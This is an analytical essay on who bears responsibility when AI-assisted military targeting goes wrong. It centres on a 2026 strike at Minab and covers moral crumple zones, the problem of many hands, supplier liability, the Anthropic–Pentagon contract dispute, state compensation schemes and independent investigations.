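*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for operators who are blamed when a complex system fails, even though they had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

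Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. This was a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer the level from another tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the blockages that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a headline.

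A later case shows that an operator can be at fault and still take too much of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving, but prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

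Targeting operators are at risk of becoming crumple zones, people who take the blame for failures they had little control over. They are junior, they are the last to handle the file before the commander, and the log records every click they make but probably not who set the daily quota. A headquarters that logs approvals should therefore also log who decided how many targets to process, how many reviewers to assign and when the list was due.

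Elish's idea could also become an excuse for anyone who works with a complicated machine. Accident investigators use a check called the substitution test, in which they ask whether another trained person with the same screen and the same time would have made the same mistake. A headquarters that plants false target files can answer with figures, because it knows how many other officers miss the same kind of error.

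Blame can also shift from people to software. After Minab, one newsletter reported in its headline that the Pentagon blamed AI. Commanders would benefit from this account, because nobody can court-martial a program and it would leave out the people who approved the old entries.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. This fits Minab better than a responsibility gap does. The failures there included poor upkeep of the database, Hegseth's staff cuts and the commanders' reported approval of old entries.

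Everyone in such a chain can feel nearly innocent because one person's carelessness adds relatively few errors when the others stay careful. Suppose three people each check a target independently and each catches half of the errors, so 12.5 percent of errors get past all three. If one of them becomes careless and catches only 20 percent, the share that gets through rises to 20 percent. That person can truthfully say that their carelessness added only 7.5 percentage points. But if all three become equally careless, 51 percent of errors get through, an increase of about 39 points, which is far more than three times 7.5. The person who supervises all three can see this combined effect, which none of them can see from their own work alone.

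If two people each had a good chance to prevent a death and neglected it, each may be fully to blame, and finding a third person at fault does not make the first two less guilty. Blame should therefore not be treated as a fixed amount to share out. Compensation is different because someone has to decide how much each party pays.

What people could fairly answer for depends on what they controlled and could have known.

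| Person | Controls | Can know | Could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data custodian | Database entries and their review | Which entries are overdue | Leaving an old entry unmarked |
| Developer | The model's design and training | Test results and known weaknesses | Hiding a weakness or not looking for one |
| Integrator | Which sources and warnings reach the screen | How the connected parts fail together | A warning that gets lost between systems |
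| Tester | The test cases and pass mark | Error rates under test conditions | Passing a system on cases unlike its real work |
| Procurement official | Contract terms and deadlines | What the supplier promised and the testers found | Buying a system without access to its logs and error rates |
| Operator | What goes into the target file | The evidence on the screen and its sources | Skipping a check there was time to make |
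| Lawyer | Legal advice on the strike | Whether the stated facts justify it | Not asking how old those facts are |
| Approving commander | Approval, delay and often the pace | The warnings and how long reviewers had | Ignoring a warning or approving without a real review |
| Political leader | War aims, budgets and staffing | What officials say the cuts will do | Demanding a pace that makes checks impossible |

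The integrator gets the least attention. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) describe integrators as the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation and translate between its developers and users. Their paper concerns decisions to go to war, but the job is much the same in targeting. They argue that integrators are invisible when they do the job well, and that when something fails, people usually blame "design faults" or "user error" instead.

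In the Minab case, it is not clear whether the databases' update notices appeared on Maven's screen. Somebody had to decide which fields Maven would import and where they would appear. If that person left out the notices, the decision may have mattered more than anything an operator did on the day of the strike. No public account identifies the person, who could have been a Palantir engineer, another contractor or an officer.

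Bode goes further and argues that agency, the ability to choose and act, is distributed between people and machines and emerges from how they interact. This is a convincing description, since an officer who starts from a ranked list will make different choices from one who starts from an empty map. But using it to assign blame would be dangerous, because everyone involved could point to somebody else or to the software. Bode avoids this problem by noting that the design of an AI system reflects its makers' choices. Even if a ranking influenced the commander, an investigator can ask the people who chose the ranking criteria why they chose them.

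### What suppliers can see

Suppliers differ a lot in how much they know about how their products are used. Palantir builds the platform that operators look at, while a company that makes a language model may never see what is on the operators' screens. According to Fortune (2026), Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the software platforms and cloud services that hosted Claude on classified networks.

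In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike. Amodei said "we don't know exactly how these models were used", but he also said he thought the strike had complied with the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) objected that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether its users obeyed the principle.

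The objection is mostly right. Amodei may have been relying on the Pentagon's general assurance that people approve every strike, which makes his assumption a reasonable guess but is weak evidence for it. The principle also requires very little, because a commander can satisfy it by approving 200 targets with one signature. Amodei told Manson and Chang that Minab illustrated why the principle was so important, but if a person did make the final decision, Minab is better evidence that a human decision is not enough.

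Model developers learn a good deal about military use in general. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of documents about deals that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The agreements allowed the companies to receive briefings on military missions and threats, and required them to forecast the risks of their own products. A February 2026 amendment let OpenAI send engineers to work inside combatant commands. The amendment also has a "System Oversight" section, but the government blacked out all of it. The Google and xAI documents that The Intercept received have no such section.

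A company with engineers in a headquarters cannot claim to know nothing about how people there use its model. But its engineers may know that staff use the model to summarise reports and still not know which summary led to which strike. The company could fairly answer for what its engineers knew about how staff used the model, for example if the engineers saw staff accept summaries without reading them and told nobody.

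Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. A buyer could reduce this conflict by having an independent laboratory test the model on local cases before relying on the company's risk forecasts.

### What protects suppliers in court

American law gives military suppliers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned after a helicopter crash, the Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of.

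Families of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies involved in making the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that the government owed no duty of reasonable care to the people its forces fired on in combat, and that the manufacturers should not owe one either. The court reached this result even though the passengers were civilians and the attack was a mistake. A lawsuit by the Minab families against Palantir would face the same obstacle.

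The protection has limits. In 2024 a jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay three Iraqis $42 million over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, and a dispute about contractors who disobey military instructions has reached the Supreme Court. *Boyle* may also fit a language model poorly, because a company that designs a model for the general public and then sells it to the Pentagon did not build it to the government's specifications.

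The warning condition gives suppliers a good reason to disclose the dangers they know about, but no reason to look for others. A contract could give them one by requiring tests on agreed cases after every update and making the supplier pay if it skipped them. These terms would also address Palantir's statement that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in them. Its position on the data is reasonable, since other people own them, but Palantir helps decide whether Maven shows how old the data are and could fairly be held responsible for that.

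### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute was about whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its product. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and OpenAI reportedly completed its own deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day before the strike on Minab.

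On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Central Command reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran, including to identify targets.

In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington, considering a different rule, upheld the company's exclusion by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

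Few governments would want a company to be able to switch off part of a headquarters' software during a war because the company disagreed with an operation, and voters cannot remove its directors. But a company that believes its model is too unreliable for a task should not have to sell it for that task.

The dispute had little bearing on advisory systems, however. Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions covered software that recommends a target to a person, so staff could still have used Claude in exactly the same way on 28 February even if the Pentagon had accepted both in full. Contract terms on the age of evidence, error rates or time for review would have been more relevant to Minab, but the published accounts of the dispute do not mention any.

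A government that insists on "any lawful use" of a product, and so decides every use itself, takes on most of the responsibility for those uses. Amodei seems to accept this division, telling Manson and Chang that "you basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers". The supplier still answers for the product's known faults, and for selling it to a customer it has reason to think will misuse it. A sensible contract would let the supplier warn, publish test results and decline to renew, but not interfere with a running system.

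### Making the state pay

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed "war torts", a form of state liability for civilian harm in war. In the later, broader version, a state would pay for the harm it causes to civilians whether or not the attack was lawful. The families of the 12 warehouse workers would then receive compensation even if everyone at the headquarters had done their job well. They would not have to prove that anyone was careless or that AI was involved, which matters when the evidence is classified.

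Liability should also encourage more careful checking, and we can make a rough estimate of the incentive. In the earlier example, 333 hours of review prevented 8 wrong strikes. If each strike would have killed three people, the reviews saved 24 lives. The 1996 settlement for Flight 655 came to about $250,000 per Iranian victim. At that rate, the reviews would save the state about $6 million in compensation, or $18,000 per hour of work. Even at the $6,000 per death that the United States paid after the Kunduz hospital attack, they would save over $400 an hour, more than an analyst costs.

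On these figures, careful review already pays for itself, so the price of a life may not be what keeps armies from doing it. A commander in the first week of a war is short of time, not money, and the compensation comes out of somebody else's budget. $6 million is also almost nothing to a military that spends close to a trillion dollars a year. A rich state might treat the payments as a cost of fighting, while the same payments could ruin a poor state that was defending itself. Strict liability would also give governments another reason to deny that a strike killed anyone. It needs a treaty too, and the states that bomb most often have the least reason to sign one.

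A national scheme that pays victims without deciding who was at fault would be easier to create. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines in a similar way, funded by a small tax on each dose. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways societies already share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A levy on military software contracts could make suppliers help fund such a scheme without a lawsuit.

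The existing American arrangements are much weaker. The Foreign Claims Act covers harm that American troops cause abroad in events such as road accidents, but not in combat. Congress has allowed the Pentagon up to $3 million a year for condolence payments, and in 2020 the Pentagon paid nothing. Compensation at the Flight 655 rate for the 156 deaths counted by Minab's prosecutor would cost about $39 million, or 13 times that annual limit.

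The main objection to paying compensation without establishing fault is that nobody learns anything from it. A family may receive a cheque and never learn why the school was on the target list, and Sparrow's argument suggests that they are also owed an explanation. Accepting a payment should therefore not require them to give up their claim to an investigation.

### Assigning duties and investigating failures

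Assigning duties in advance would do the most to address the problem of many hands. Before a system goes into use, a document would name who maintains each database, who decides which warnings reach the screen, and who sets the daily limit on targets. After a wrong strike, investigators would start from that list instead of arguing about who had which duty.

But an organisation can also use such a list to create crumple zones on purpose, by giving junior people duties they cannot carry out. Nobody should receive a duty without the information, time and authority it requires. An operator who must "ensure that all targets are current" but cannot request a new picture or hold a target has been set up to take the blame, as has a data custodian with two staff and 10,000 overdue entries.

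An independent investigation could follow the evidence across agencies and companies, which a command does badly when it investigates itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a useful model. It looks for causes without assigning blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so people have less to fear from being candid. Investigators of air strikes would need security clearances and the power to question suppliers. Armed forces would object that outsiders might expose intelligence sources. Prosecutors would object that witnesses might talk freely to the investigators and then refuse to talk to prosecutors.

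In 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. In January 2025 an independent commission led by a former justice minister found that the Dutch had relied too heavily on American information. No internal inquiry had made that problem so clear to the public. But the report came almost ten years after the strike, too late to affect the campaign or most of the careers involved.

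A cheaper option would be to expand public reporting. A 2017 law required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress every year. Congress could also require these reports to identify whether each confirmed failure arose in the data, the integration, the time allowed for review or the decision to approve. If the reports attributed nearly every failure to operators year after year, readers would have reason to suspect that operators were being blamed for failures that arose elsewhere.

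The Pentagon would choose the categories, so an outside auditor would have to check a sample. Commanders might also object that an enemy could learn from the reports which deceptions work. Publishing six months late and leaving out technical details would answer most of that objection, since the enemy already knows which building was hit.
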